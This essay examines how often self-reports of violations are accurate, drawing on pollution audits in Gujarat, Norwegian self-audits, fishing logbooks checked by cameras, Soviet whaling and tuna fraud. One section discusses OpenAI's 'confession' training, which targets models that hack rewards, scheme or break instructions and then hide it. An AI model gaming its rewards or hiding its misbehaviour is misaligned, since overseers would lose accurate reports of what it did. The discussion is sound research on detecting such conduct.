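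The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose about half of them at random, assigned their auditors at random, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning the plant. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

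Towards the end of the second year, the engineers repeated measurements at plants in both groups, which gave the researchers an independent measure. At plants that hired their own auditor, the auditors found 93% of readings for airborne particles within the legal limit, and 73% of readings lay in a narrow band just below it. When the engineers measured, only 41% were within the limit and 19% in the band. (Clustering of this kind can be a warning sign even where nobody measures again.) For all pollutants together, the results of Duflo and colleagues imply the following:

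| | Plant hired its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, by the engineers' measurements | 44% | 39% |
| Readings above the limit, by the auditors' reports | 16% | 33% |
| Second figure as a share of the first | 35% | 86% |

The last row is a rough estimate of the reporting rate, r, and the reform more than doubled it. Reported violations also doubled, although the engineers found slightly fewer violations at these plants than at the others. If the board had seen only the auditors' reports, it could have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse.

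Part of the gap may reflect honest readings, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters properly that day, whereas the engineers came unannounced. But plants in both groups scheduled their audits in advance, so this can't easily explain the difference between the groups. Better auditors can't explain that difference either, because some audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant that had not hired it.

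The reform also reduced pollution itself. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors, mostly because they put less into the water. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants strongly affect the average. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to about 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, since the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many were still above it. These plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's responses were closure warnings or disconnections, compared with less than 10% when a plant was less than 50% over.

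The economic models allow for the worrying possibility that pressure on violators only makes violations go unreported. In this experiment, the board kept its penalties unchanged and got more reliable reports, and the worst polluters polluted less. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

The researchers could not randomise the four changes separately, so nobody knows whether a cheaper version would work. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but other things may have changed at the same time. A plant with very high readings could also still risk filing no audit. About three in ten plants filed none in a given year, some because they considered themselves exempt, and the reform did not significantly change that share.

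The reform is hard to apply to a company that reports on itself, because a regulator can assign a new auditor but can't replace the company as the witness to its own conduct. Repeat measurements and rewards for accuracy could still work there if inspectors can measure what was reported when they arrive, which is possible with factory smoke but not with fish discarded at sea.

### Self-audits and inspections in Norway

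Norway's environmental agency ran an experiment that directly compared self-reports with inspections. In 2007 it began enforcing rules on hazardous substances in goods such as toys, electronics and building products, which about 2,000 firms were importing from Asia. It knew little about these firms and could not afford to check them all, so it randomly chose which to inspect, which to send a self-audit form and which to leave alone. Inspectors filled in the same form, and agency officials then judged from each form whether the firm had broken a rule.

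*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) analysed 534 of these audits from the first three years. Inspectors found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, but only 30% of the self-audits revealed any. (Telle describes this as 80% fewer, but 30 is 44% below 54.) If the inspectors missed nothing, the self-audits exposed about 56% of the firms in violation, but inspectors probably missed some, which would make the true share lower. Because there were only 114 visits, the gap of 24 percentage points could plausibly be between 14 and 34.

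It is less clear that the firms were hiding anything. Telle notes that the firms may not have known the rules, and that they and the inspectors may have noticed different kinds of violation. He called the gap evasive reporting in 2012, but used the more neutral "under-reporting" in the abstract of the journal version, Telle (2013).

The penalties also suggest that ignorance played a part. The agency usually answered a first violation with a warning letter and a deadline, and reserved criminal referrals for cases such as falsified records. Admitting a violation therefore risked little beyond the cost of fixing it, far less than being caught lying. Some firms may have thought discovery so unlikely that silence was still worth the risk, but others probably did not know what was in their toys.

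Before the audits began, the agency wrote to some of the importers, again chosen at random, to announce that it would audit more firms. The letter had no detectable effect. Inspections and self-audits together found violations at 41% of the firms that received it and 33% of those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Telle suspects that firms expected a warning before any punishment and so had no reason to act until they were caught. In the terms used earlier, a higher p makes little difference if the penalty is close to zero.

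Being audited seems to have had more effect than the announcement. A year later, 26% of the audited firms were in violation, compared with 41% of the others. The improvement was larger after an inspector's visit (28 percentage points) than after a self-audit (12 points). Telle interprets this as better compliance, which may well be right, but nearly four fifths of all the audits were self-audits, so some firms may just have learned which answers cause trouble. Telle adjusted for the type of the later audit and got almost the same result, but that adjustment can't show whether firms improved their products or just learned what to report. Counting only later audits done by visit would be a better test, though it would leave very few firms.

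Even so, this experiment comes closest to a regulated company reporting on itself. Real firms filled in the forms, with the help of any managers and lawyers they had, and sent their answers to an authority that could act on them.

### Training a model to confess

The newest experiment concerns an AI model's reports about itself. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that score well, and a model can learn a shortcut that earns the reward without doing what the user asked, though the result may still look correct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early proof of concept for getting models to report when they have taken such a shortcut or broken an instruction.

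OpenAI has experimented with training a model to write a separate report, called a confession, in addition to its answer. The confession should state any rules the model broke and anything it was unsure about. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests Confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the training rewards an honest confession even if the answer was deceptive. OpenAI tried this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tests designed to provoke scheming, hacking or disregard for instructions.

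OpenAI tried to set the event penalty, f, to zero by rewarding the confession separately, so that the model could admit to cheating on the task without losing reward. The main result is the reporting rate, which here is the share of actual misbehaviour that the model admits. Because the researchers deliberately provoked the misbehaviour, they were better placed than most regulators to know how much of it there was. But a model that admits nearly everything in such tests could still fail to report kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to provoke, or that it does not recognise as misbehaviour.

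Even a very high admission rate would be weak evidence about what companies report. OpenAI controls the model's rewards and can keep training it until its confessions improve. No regulator has that power over a company, and a company that reports stands to lose much more than the fine. A company's report also depends on several people. An engineer may read the confession, a manager may decide that it isn't an incident, and a lawyer may advise against putting it in writing.

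The confession reaches only the developer. If the method works, developers will learn of more incidents than they do now and will have to decide whether to tell anyone else about each one.

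## Fishing logbooks before and after cameras were installed

Fishing logbooks provide a higher-stakes test of reporting than a coin toss. When a regulator puts cameras on fishing boats, the same crews keep filling in logbooks under the same duty to report, but someone ashore can now check their entries. The cameras raise the detection probability, p, and leave the event penalty, f, roughly unchanged. If the reported number of seabirds caught per hook then jumps, either the true count, N, or the reporting rate, r, has risen.

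Regulators did not choose the boats or the dates at random, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain a change in the logbooks. One way to narrow down the cause is to also look at a quantity that somebody was already checking before the cameras were installed.

### Two Australian fisheries

On 1 July 2015 the Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA) introduced cameras in several fisheries. Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019) studied two of them in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*. In one, boats catch tuna and swordfish off the east coast with longlines (long lines of baited hooks). In the other, boats catch gummy shark with gillnets, and the study used only their fishing in Bass Strait, between the mainland and Tasmania. AFMA aims to have analysts review footage of 10% of each vessel's hauls, and it sends the results to the skipper.

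The study compared logbooks from the first two financial years with cameras to those from the previous six. It included only boats that had fished in all eight years, which left 28 of 66 in the tuna fishery and 16 of 59 in the gillnet fishery. This prevents boats that joined or left from distorting the comparison, though those that fished in all eight years may not be typical.

| Logbook entries | Before cameras | With cameras | Ratio | Earlier reporting rate, at most |
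|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tuna fishery, per 1,000 hooks* | | | | |
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 | 1.0 (not significant) | – |
| Target fish discarded | 0.70 | 1.37 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Bycatch species discarded | 3.1 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 45% |
| Marine turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 | 6 | 17% |
| Seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 | 9 | 11% |
| *Gillnet fishery, per 1,000 metres of net* | | | | |
| Target fish kept | 12.7 | 14.6 | 1.1 (not significant) | – |
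| Target fish discarded | 0.07 | 0.19 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Bycatch species discarded | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 (not significant) | – |
| Dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 11 | 9% |

The last column follows from R = N × r. If the true number of dolphins caught per metre of net stayed the same, and crews with cameras reported no more than they caught, then crews without cameras reported at most one in eleven. The share would be even lower if crews with cameras also failed to report some, or if the cameras made them fish more carefully.

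These ratios are rough because the events are so rare. Even with cameras, crews reported one seabird per 185,000 hooks. The 99% confidence interval for the ninefold increase in reported seabirds runs from almost no increase to nearly twice the estimate.

### Why the landed catch matters

A ninefold rise in reported seabirds could in principle mean more birds around the boats. The fish that crews keep offer a comparison. Somebody verifies that catch when it comes ashore, so skippers already had good reason to log it correctly, and a camera should change little about how they do so. If the fishing itself had changed, for instance because fish had moved into the area or skippers had become better at finding them, the kept catch should have risen too.

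In the tuna fishery, the reported kept catch barely changed, while reported discards of the same target species doubled. In the gillnet fishery, the kept catch rose by about 15%, which was not significant at the strict 1% level that Emery and colleagues used and was far smaller than the elevenfold rise in dolphin reports. Entries that nobody had been able to check increased, while entries that had always been checked stayed roughly level on the same boats in the same years.

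The rise in reported discards could still have been real. If boats caught more tuna but quotas or buyers limited what they could keep, crews would have thrown the extra fish overboard and the kept catch would have stayed flat. That can't explain the increase in reported turtles, seabirds and dolphins, which no crew keeps. These animals may have become more common for reasons that did not affect tuna, but they breed slowly, and a population of turtles or dolphins cannot multiply several times over in a couple of years. They could have moved closer to the boats, but it would be quite a coincidence if several kinds did so in both fisheries just as the cameras came on. Emery and colleagues do not rule out changes in abundance or in how individual boats fished, but they think these are unlikely to account for all of the increase.

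AFMA had told the gillnet industry that better reporting of dolphins and sea lions was a main purpose of the cameras. Six months after installing them, it said it would tolerate incomplete records of discarded fish, and for the first ten months crews had to log only the weight of discards, not the number. Reports of dolphins rose sharply, while reported discards of most other species did not. This suggests that crews responded to what the regulator was going to check, although reported discards of gummy shark also rose.

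Earlier figures had also suggested under-reporting. In an Australian sardine fishery, crews reported 3.6% of the dolphin encirclements that observers recorded, according to a study that Emery and colleagues cite. Off South Australia, gillnet crews reported 27 dolphin interactions in 2010/11, when the authorities had increased monitoring, compared with 13 in the previous four years combined.

A camera may not be enough if nobody compares the footage with the logbook. In a pilot project in the Pacific state of Palau, longline vessels with cameras reported about the same catches and discards as vessels without them. The authorities could have punished non-compliance, but the pilot had no random audits and gave skippers no feedback. This evidence is only suggestive because the project was small and compared different boats. The result fits the reporting condition f < p × F, since footage that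 nobody watches adds little to p.

AFMA, on the other hand, audited logbooks but had no fixed standard for an acceptable one and no set penalty for falling short. Reports still increased, so the Australian study provides evidence about the probability of detection (p) and feedback, not about heavier penalties for concealment. It also can't establish that fear of a penalty had kept the earlier numbers low. In Hawaii's longline fishery, researchers found that crews under-reported blue sharks because they were too busy to write them down.

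### A trial with boats that had no cameras

The Australian study had no comparison group of boats that went without cameras over the same years. A smaller trial in New Zealand did. From October 2016, some boats that catch snapper on longlines off the north-east coast carried cameras, and Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020), in *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, compared their seabird reports with those from earlier years and from the rest of the fleet. Leaving aside trips with a government observer aboard, the reports were as follows:

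| Snapper boats | Birds per 1,000 hooks, 2009–16 | Birds per 1,000 hooks, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine boats in the camera trial | 0.0044 | 0.0089 |
| Other boats | 0.0023 | 0.0015 |

Reports doubled on the boats in the trial and fell by a third on the others, so a general increase in seabirds is an unlikely explanation. A statistical model that adjusted for season, location, year and differences between boats gave a smaller effect. Among the trial boats alone, a camera multiplied reported captures by 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.9, which includes no effect. With the whole fleet in the model, the factor was 2.2 (1.4 to 3.8).

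The boats volunteered, and the organisers picked them partly because they fished where black petrels feed. Their crews seem to have reported captures unusually well even before the trial, when having an observer aboard multiplied reported captures by about 1.7 on these boats and by about 13 on the others, although both figures are very uncertain. A factor of two on these boats could easily understate the effect cameras would have elsewhere.

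Five boats in the trial also fished for bluenose. On unobserved trips before the trial, they set about three million hooks and reported no seabirds. During the trial, they set about 660,000 and reported 26. At that rate, they would have reported around 120 birds before the trial. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham left bluenose out of their main analysis because the numbers were small and sporadic and the models fitted badly. That is a sensible reason not to quote a precise factor, but zero reports against an expected 120 is hard to attribute to chance, even if birds tend to be caught several at a time.

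The trial could not show why crews reported more. They may have worried about what a reviewer would find, though reviewers watched footage from only 812 of the 4,656 sets (about 17%) made with a camera aboard. Or taking part may have made them more interested in seabirds and in the people who manage the fishery.

### Vigilance or concealment

New Zealand began putting cameras on its inshore fleet in August 2023, starting with the boats that posed the greatest risk to protected species. By April 2024, 127 vessels had them. According to RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024), reported dolphin captures had risen sevenfold compared with the period from 2018 until the cameras arrived, and the reported volume of discarded fish by 46%. Reports of albatross interactions were up 3.5 times. Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction*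 (2024) notes that these numbers came from the fishers' own reports, not the footage.

Jeremy Helson, the head of the industry body Seafood New Zealand, told RNZ that the increase was probably due mostly to people being more vigilant, with some seasonal variation. Greenpeace called the same figures evidence of massive under-reporting for decades. Both explanations imply that r used to be low, but they differ on the reason. Greenpeace's description would be accurate even if every unreported dolphin had been left out by mistake.

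Inattention plausibly explains why discarded fish went unreported, since a crew sorting a large catch can easily lose count of what it throws back. It is a less believable explanation for dolphins, because a crew would notice untangling one from a net. The crew might not realise that it had to report a dolphin that swam away, but if the dolphin died, it seems more likely that the crew chose not to record it than that they overlooked it.

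The Otago Daily Times' *Fisher's fine for unreported dolphin death not enough* describes a skipper who clearly concealed a capture. The camera on his set-netter, off the Otago coast, filmed someone cutting the net, then a dead Hector's dolphin, an endangered species, sinking to the sea floor. He answered "no" to the question about protected species in his catch report. He told fisheries officers that the animal was a shag or a shark, and later claimed it was a common dolphin. A court fined him NZ$5,000 for failing to report the capture.

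Killing the dolphin accidentally was not an offence, but failing to report it was punishable. He still hid the death, even though a camera was recording. Presumably he thought that nobody would watch that part of the footage, or that reporting the death would have consequences other than a fine. The second concern would have had some basis, because Fisheries New Zealand, the government's fisheries regulator, says that its responses to captures of protected species range from small changes in fishing practice to restrictions and closures.

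### How solid are the New Zealand figures?

The April 2024 ratios are much weaker evidence than the Australian study. They compare more than five years with a few months, mostly in the southern spring and summer. Dolphins and albatrosses may be more or less common around the boats in those seasons than over a full year. The ratios were also published without a figure for landed fish on the same boats, which would have been the obvious check.

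Dolphin captures are rare, so chance also affects the counts. Suppose, for illustration, that crews reported seven dolphins when the old rate would have produced about one. With so few animals, the underlying increase could plausibly be anywhere from threefold to fourteenfold. *Fisheries New Zealand reports second highest levels Hectors dolphin bycatch decade* gives the official counts for Hector's dolphins as 15 in 2024 and eight in 2025. If the underlying capture rate were the same in both years, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

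The increase has lasted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In April 2025 the regulator said reported dolphin interactions were 6.1 times their level before cameras and described this as a sustained change in reporting, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*. The newspaper also gave increases in discards of 950% for kingfish and over 1,000% for snapper. Seafood New Zealand's *The value add of cameras* objects that 950% can mean roughly one more fish per fishing event. That is a fair point about the effect on fish stocks, but it doesn't show that the old logbooks were accurate. If crews discarded as many fish as before, an increase from 0.1 reported fish per event to 1.1 would mean they had previously left out about nine in ten. The number discarded may have changed, however, because New Zealand changed its rules on landing and discarding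 fish in 2022.

The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Annual Report to the Commission* (2026) gives yearly figures for the surface longline fleet, which show the confounders more clearly. This fleet mainly catches tuna and swordfish, and every boat in it has had a camera since January 2024.

| Year | Vessels | Seabirds reported | Seabirds per 1,000 hooks | Turtles reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
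| 2018 | 33 | 154 | 0.07 | – |
| 2019 | 28 | 141 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 2020 | 28 | 103 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 2021 | 28 | 179 | 0.12 | 57 |
| 2022 | 22 | 220 | 0.17 | 21 |
| 2023 | 20 | 279 | 0.18 | 19 |
| 2024 (cameras on all vessels) | 20 | 316 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 2025 | 16 | 184 | 0.12 | 46 |

Reported seabirds per hook more than tripled between 2020 and 2023, before the whole fleet had cameras, and rose by only another 15% in 2024. Comparing 2024 with the average of the previous six years shows a doubling, but crediting it to the cameras could overstate their effect. Some crews may have improved their reporting because they knew that cameras were coming, or birds may have become more common around the boats. The fleet also shrank by half between 2018 and 2025. If the boats that left were the worst reporters, the average reporting rate would have risen even if no skipper reported differently.

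Turtle reports show why short comparisons can mislead. They tripled in 2021, before there were fleet-wide cameras, fell to their lowest level in 2024, the first year with them, and almost quadrupled in 2025. The ministry had made circle hooks compulsory in August 2023, after the earlier spike, which may have reduced the number of turtles actually caught in 2024. But the 2025 figure suggests that catches also depend a good deal on where the turtles are.

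Before cameras, the 2025 drop in reported seabird captures would have been impossible to interpret. Since October 2024, longline boats have had to use either hook-shielding devices or a combination of bird-scaring lines, weighted lines and night setting. Cameras recorded 92% of the hooks set in 2025, up from 88% the year before, so a sudden collapse in honest reporting is less likely than it would have been in 2018. A real fall in captures is the more likely explanation. The Ministry for Primary Industries is more cautious and wants several years of camera-monitored data before it compares years.

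### When the crew records more than the reviewer

Counts from camera footage can also be wrong. In *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data*, Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2023) went back to the Australian tuna fishery and compared five years of logbooks with reviewers' counts from footage of the same hauls.

The two records were close for kept tuna and swordfish, with average differences below 15% of the catch for all the main species. They agreed much less on discards, and the logbook number was often higher. Crews recorded more discarded yellowfin and bigeye tuna than the reviewers did, by more than half of the average catch. Much of this difference came from reviewers' difficulty identifying species, because crews release many fish without bringing them aboard. When Emery and colleagues combined all discarded tunas, the reviewers' total was generally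 higher, which suggests that crews were leaving some out.

Crews recorded more sharks than reviewers did, even after lumping. For their own safety, crews often cut sharks off the line before the camera can see them, and other sharks drop off on their own. Bad weather, poor light and dirty lenses hide still more. Cameras hardly raise p for animals that never come into view, which might also be why reports of protected sharks, unlike those of seabirds and turtles, did not rise when cameras were installed.

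The extra sharks are fairly good evidence of honesty, because a skipper who wrote down only what a reviewer could prove would not have logged them. For seabirds, marine mammals and turtles, the two records matched exactly on about half of the hauls, and where they differed, neither was consistently higher. The averages hide differences between boats. Several vessels logged no discarded tuna or billfish although reviewers had counted some, and a few persistently under-reported bycatch and discards. The 2023 report recommends dealing with those boats individually, setting clear tolerances for errors and considering stronger penalties.

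New Zealand's newest official figure is more favourable. The Ministry for Primary Industries says that in 2025 fishers reported 97% of the protected species captures that reviewers found in camera footage. This is probably a great improvement, but it isn't the reporting rate, r, because it excludes captures that the cameras missed, and crews know where the cameras point. The way reviewers choose footage could also raise the figure. Seafood New Zealand says they reviewed about 27% of the inshore footage from the year to June 2025, focusing partly on trips with protected species interactions. If reviewers watch a trip because the skipper reported a capture, the two records are bound to agree. The ministry says it selects longline footage at random, with more review where the risk is higher, which would avoid the problem for that fleet.

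From 2018 to 2023, human observers recorded 0.33 seabirds per 1,000 hooks on the longline trips they joined, about three times the rate crews reported across the fleet. Crews with cameras have reported rates of 0.20 and 0.12, both below the observers' rate. The new hook rules may explain part of this difference, and observers may have sailed on riskier trips, but cameras and crews could also both be missing birds. This will be hard to check because observer coverage dropped substantially as the cameras went in, according to Fisheries New Zealand's *Observer Coverage Summary*.

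A bill before New Zealand's parliament in 2026 would change how the authorities handle the footage, as RNZ's *Olympian Blair Tuke calls on government to scrap Fisheries legislation* (2026) reported. Canterbury's regional council wants the public to be able to see the footage. Moana New Zealand, a large Māori-owned seafood company, considers the ministry's checks sufficient and opposes publication because it wants to protect its crews' privacy, but said it could consider letting an independent officer of Parliament review the recordings.

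## Quota catches recalculated from independent records

Cameras can only check catches made after their installation. For earlier years, researchers need a second existing record, such as a secret internal report, auction figures or the evidence in a criminal case. If it covers the same animals as the official count, they can calculate the reporting rate, r, instead of assuming it.

### Soviet whaling

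The Soviet Union signed the 1946 whaling convention, under which the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set catch limits, protected some species and required accurate catch reports. From 1948, Soviet fleets secretly broke these rules for about three decades. The industry's own reports stayed classified until after the Cold War, when former Soviet biologists who had preserved some of the material began to publish the real figures. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, set the most recent corrected totals against what Moscow had told the IWC. For the Antarctic from 1946 to 1986, they give these numbers:

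| Species | Reported | Killed | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern right whale | 4 | 3,368 | 0.1% |
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 6% |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 28% |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 | 34% |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 56% |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 64% |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 118% |
| All species, including others | 185,768 | 338,336 | 55% |

Reporting a whale generally used up part of the catch limit, and reporting a protected one meant admitting a violation. The reporting rate was lowest for the species whose kills were most awkward to admit. Right whales were fully protected throughout, and the IWC restricted humpback hunting more and more tightly, at one point to a three-day season, before banning it across the Southern Hemisphere in 1963. An analyst who applied the overall reporting rate of 55% to humpbacks would have estimated about 4,900 kills, a tenth of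 the real number.

Fin whales, by contrast, were over-reported, with about 8,000 more in the official record than the fleets killed. Ivashchenko and Clapham aren't sure why. The government may have needed to report enough legal catches to account for the oil and meat. A historian has suggested that the inflated reports were meant to end the season early for competitors, but a quick check of the data did not support this.

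The worldwide total also hides some under-reporting, because the fleets over-reported some species. They killed about 532,500 whales and reported 355,400, a gap of roughly 177,000. Counted species by species, they under-reported some by a total of about 190,000 whales and over-reported others by about 13,000. In the North Pacific, the overall reporting rate was 87%, but the Soviet Union reported only 11 of the 681 right whales its fleets killed there. The eastern population of North Pacific right whales now numbers about 30.

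The fleets had to meet state production targets as well as international limits. Meeting a target earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of salary, and state planners often set the next target at whatever the fleet had just achieved. In 1966, 73% of the whales that one North Pacific fleet killed were illegal catches, and the fleet still missed its target. Two years later, it received two telegrams at once, one calling the hunting of undersized whales unacceptable and the other suggesting that it produce 12,000 tonnes more than planned. The whalers avoided illegal animals for a while, but after catching nothing in three days, they went back to killing them. They killed so many whales to meet the domestic targets, and their government hid it because of the international limits.

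Other countries had noticed. The Soviet Union doubled its Antarctic fleets from two to four while accepting a 20% share of the catch, which two fleets could easily have taken. Norwegian whalers accused the Soviets of cheating in meetings at home, but nobody formally accused them at the IWC, partly for fear that the Soviet Union would walk out. The convention also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. In the economic models' terms, the detection probability, p, was well above zero, but the concealment penalty, F, was close to zero.

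Norway first proposed international observers in 1954. Soviet delegates, often with Japanese help, delayed them until 1972. In the last season without them, three Soviet fleets took more than twice their Antarctic quota, plus 11,221 sperm whales. The large-scale illegal catches stopped once observers were in place. The observers were probably much of the reason, because the scarcity of whales would have reduced the catch eventually but doesn't explain such an abrupt end.

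Some cheating continued under the observer scheme. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet crews illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in its first year. Catcher boats radioed ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer for the half hour it took to cut up the whale. Soviet ships carried Japanese observers and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones, and some of the Japanese observers knew about illegal catches at a time when the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Like the auditors in Gujarat whom the factories paid, they had a reason to overlook violations.

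The corrected totals are unusually reliable. Clapham and colleagues (2005) counted 48,702 southern humpbacks in *Humpback Whale Catches in the Southern Ocean*, only 19 fewer than the later figure, although both counts rely largely on the same documents. The North Pacific total is less certain because the true sperm whale data for three years are missing. In *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell put the minimum at 190,183 whales, about 4,000 below the figure used above. Fleets also had targets to meet, and some of their internal reports to Moscow seem to have overstated catches of certain species.

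### Southern bluefin tuna

The whaling figures come from the people who did the whaling, while the second record for southern bluefin tuna comes from the market. The fish is extremely valuable, and most of the world's catch is eaten as sashimi in Japan, much of it after being auctioned at a wholesale market.

Australia, Japan and New Zealand introduced catch limits for southern bluefin tuna in 1985, and a cut of around 50% in 1989 made them restrictive for Japan's longline boats for the first time. From then on, every tuna that a boat reported counted against its country's limit. In 2005, Australia presented an analysis of Japanese auction data which suggested that the markets had sold far more southern bluefin than boats had reported catching. Australia and Japan agreed to an independent review.

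The panel's 2006 report is confidential, but *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) describes its results using the public minutes of the international commission that manages the stock. The excess was about 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005. From 1990 onwards, the estimated unreported catch exceeded Japan's reported catch in total, and in some years was more than twice as large. If Japanese boats took all of it, they reported less than half of their catch over that period and less than a third in the worst years.

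The gap between market and reported catch became large when the catch limit began to restrict Japan's fleet, which is consistent with an incentive to under-report. For 1984 to 1988, when the fleet was not reaching its limit, the gap was −3% or 7%, depending on which of the panel's two sets of estimates is used.

These numbers depend on several uncertain corrections. There are two sets because the panel could not agree on those corrections. Some tuna passed through more than one market, so adding up the sales counts it more than once. Imports and farmed Australian fish went through the same auctions. Tuna can stay frozen for years, so scientists had to assume when the boats had caught it. Most importantly, supermarkets and other large buyers bought some fish directly, outside the auctions. Suppose the auctions sold 10,000 tonnes in a year. If a third of all the fish bypassed them, the true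 total was 15,000 tonnes, and if half did, it was 20,000.

The assumption about direct sales also affects the argument about motive, because if more fish bypassed the auctions than the panel assumed, boats were already under-reporting in the 1980s, before the quota gave them a reason to. Polacheck and Davies mention tax as a possible motive but have no evidence for it.

It is also unclear who caught the fish and how they hid the catch. The observer data don't support the obvious guess that crews on legal trips wrote down only part of their catch. On the high seas in the early 1990s, boats with an observer reported slightly higher catch rates than the observer did, and boats without one reported about the same rates. In New Zealand waters, where observers covered nearly every trip in later years, catch rates were no higher than those the fleet reported elsewhere.

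Fishing out of season is a more promising explanation. The official season covered at most 36% of the days on which Japan's registered southern bluefin boats could have fished. In December 1996, a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners, 40 of them identified as Japanese, on a ground that Japan had closed. Crews may also have recorded southern bluefin as bigeye, which looks much the same once gutted and frozen. After 1989, logged fishing rose steeply in a part of the Indian Ocean that Japan had never formally closed, while reported catches of southern bluefin there stayed low. The crews may have been catching bigeye, as they claimed, but they logged enough trips to have caught much of the missing tuna.

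Japan acknowledged a substantial unreported catch for 2005, and the commission cut Japan's allowance by about half. This concession is significant, but it covers only one year out of twenty. Polacheck and Davies worked for Australia's national research agency. Australia was a party to the dispute, and its own tuna farms were under a parallel review for possible over-catch. I am more inclined to trust that there was a large excess than to trust any particular tonnage.

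### Herring and sprat in the Baltic

Swedish trawlers in the Baltic catch herring and sprat together, and each species has its own quota. A crew running out of quota for one species can record some of that catch as the other, or not record it at all. There was no single auction system to check the records against, so Hentati-Sundberg, Hjelm and Österblom (2014), in *Does fisheries management incentivize non-compliance?*, used how much the boats fished to estimate what they should have caught.

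Crews had to report both their catch and their fishing effort every day, but the quotas limited only the catch. As The Fish Site's *Estimated misreported fish catches may have led to incorrect Baltic fishing quotas* explains, a skipper therefore gained nothing by lying about effort, and the authorities could easily see which boats were out. The researchers estimated catches for 1996 to 2009, and their estimates were significantly higher than the reported catches for herring from 2002 to 2006 and for sprat from 2002 to 2009. They also concluded that crews had misreported the mix of species throughout the study period.

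This is the weakest of the second records. The effort figures come from the same logbooks as the catches, and converting effort into tonnes requires a model. For herring from 1996 to 2000, the model estimated a smaller catch than crews had reported. The researchers had not expected this and attributed it to a flaw in the estimate. If the model was too low in those years, it could be too high in others. However, it fitted the data well from 2002 to 2006, when its estimates suggested that herring catches were under-reported.

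Other evidence supports the general conclusion. Courts had convicted several fishermen, some as late as 2008, of under-reporting and transferring catches to foreign vessels. Earlier economic modelling implied that the fleet would have lost money on the catches it reported. Hentati-Sundberg and colleagues found that the fleet could catch 137% more than it needed to fill its quotas. Spare capacity doesn't prove under-reporting, but the Soviet case also involved far more boats than the official catch required.

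### Cod recorded as haddock

Carlos Rafael owned 32 fishing vessels and a seafood company in New Bedford, Massachusetts. From 2012 to January 2016, he told the US fisheries agency that his boats had landed haddock or another plentiful species when they had landed cod, sole or other fish with strict quotas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of One of the Nation's Largest Commercial Fishing Businesses Sentenced* (2017) puts the misreported fish at about 782,812 pounds, or 355 tonnes. Prosecutors said the false records let him keep fishing while his competitors sat idle.

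The fish did reach the shore, where a dealer's report is supposed to provide a check on the skipper's. Rafael controlled both reports, so they could agree and both be wrong. He sold much of the fish to a New York wholesaler for bags of cash. Observers provided little additional check. According to the Conservation Law Foundation's *Victim Impact Statement* (2017), the agency could afford to put them on only 14% of the region's trips for cod and similar fish in the previous year.

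The scheme came to light after federal agents posed as gangsters who wanted to buy Rafael's business. He told them he had received $668,000 in cash in his latest dealings with the New York buyer. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and fined him $200,000. A later order required him to forfeit four boats and 34 fishing permits, according to WBUR's *Fishing Magnate 'The Codfather' Must Forfeit 4 Boats, 34 Permits* (2017).

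His guilty plea is better evidence than a model that the misreporting took place, but it doesn't cover everything he caught. The Department of Justice said at the time that the indictment alleged 815,812 pounds, about 4% more than the final figure. Prosecutors also had no need to count fish outside the period they charged. Without the true total of cod and sole that his boats landed, nobody can tell whether the 355 tonnes he hid was a tenth of it or most of it.

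### From false catches to a wrong quota

Scientists estimate the size of a fish stock partly from the fleet's catch, and managers use that estimate to set the next quota. A false catch figure can raise or lower the quota, depending on what else the scientists know.

Suppose a fish stock of 100,000 tonnes grows by 20,000 tonnes a year before subtracting the catch. Crews catch 30,000 tonnes a year and report half of it. If, for simplicity, growth stays constant, 70,000 tonnes are left after three years.

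Suppose the scientists know the stock's starting size and growth but have had no survey since. They subtract the reported 15,000 tonnes a year and conclude that the stock has risen to 115,000 tonnes. If managers allow boats to catch 15% of the stock, they set a quota of 17,250 tonnes when it should be 10,500. Wernerheim and Haedrich described this danger.

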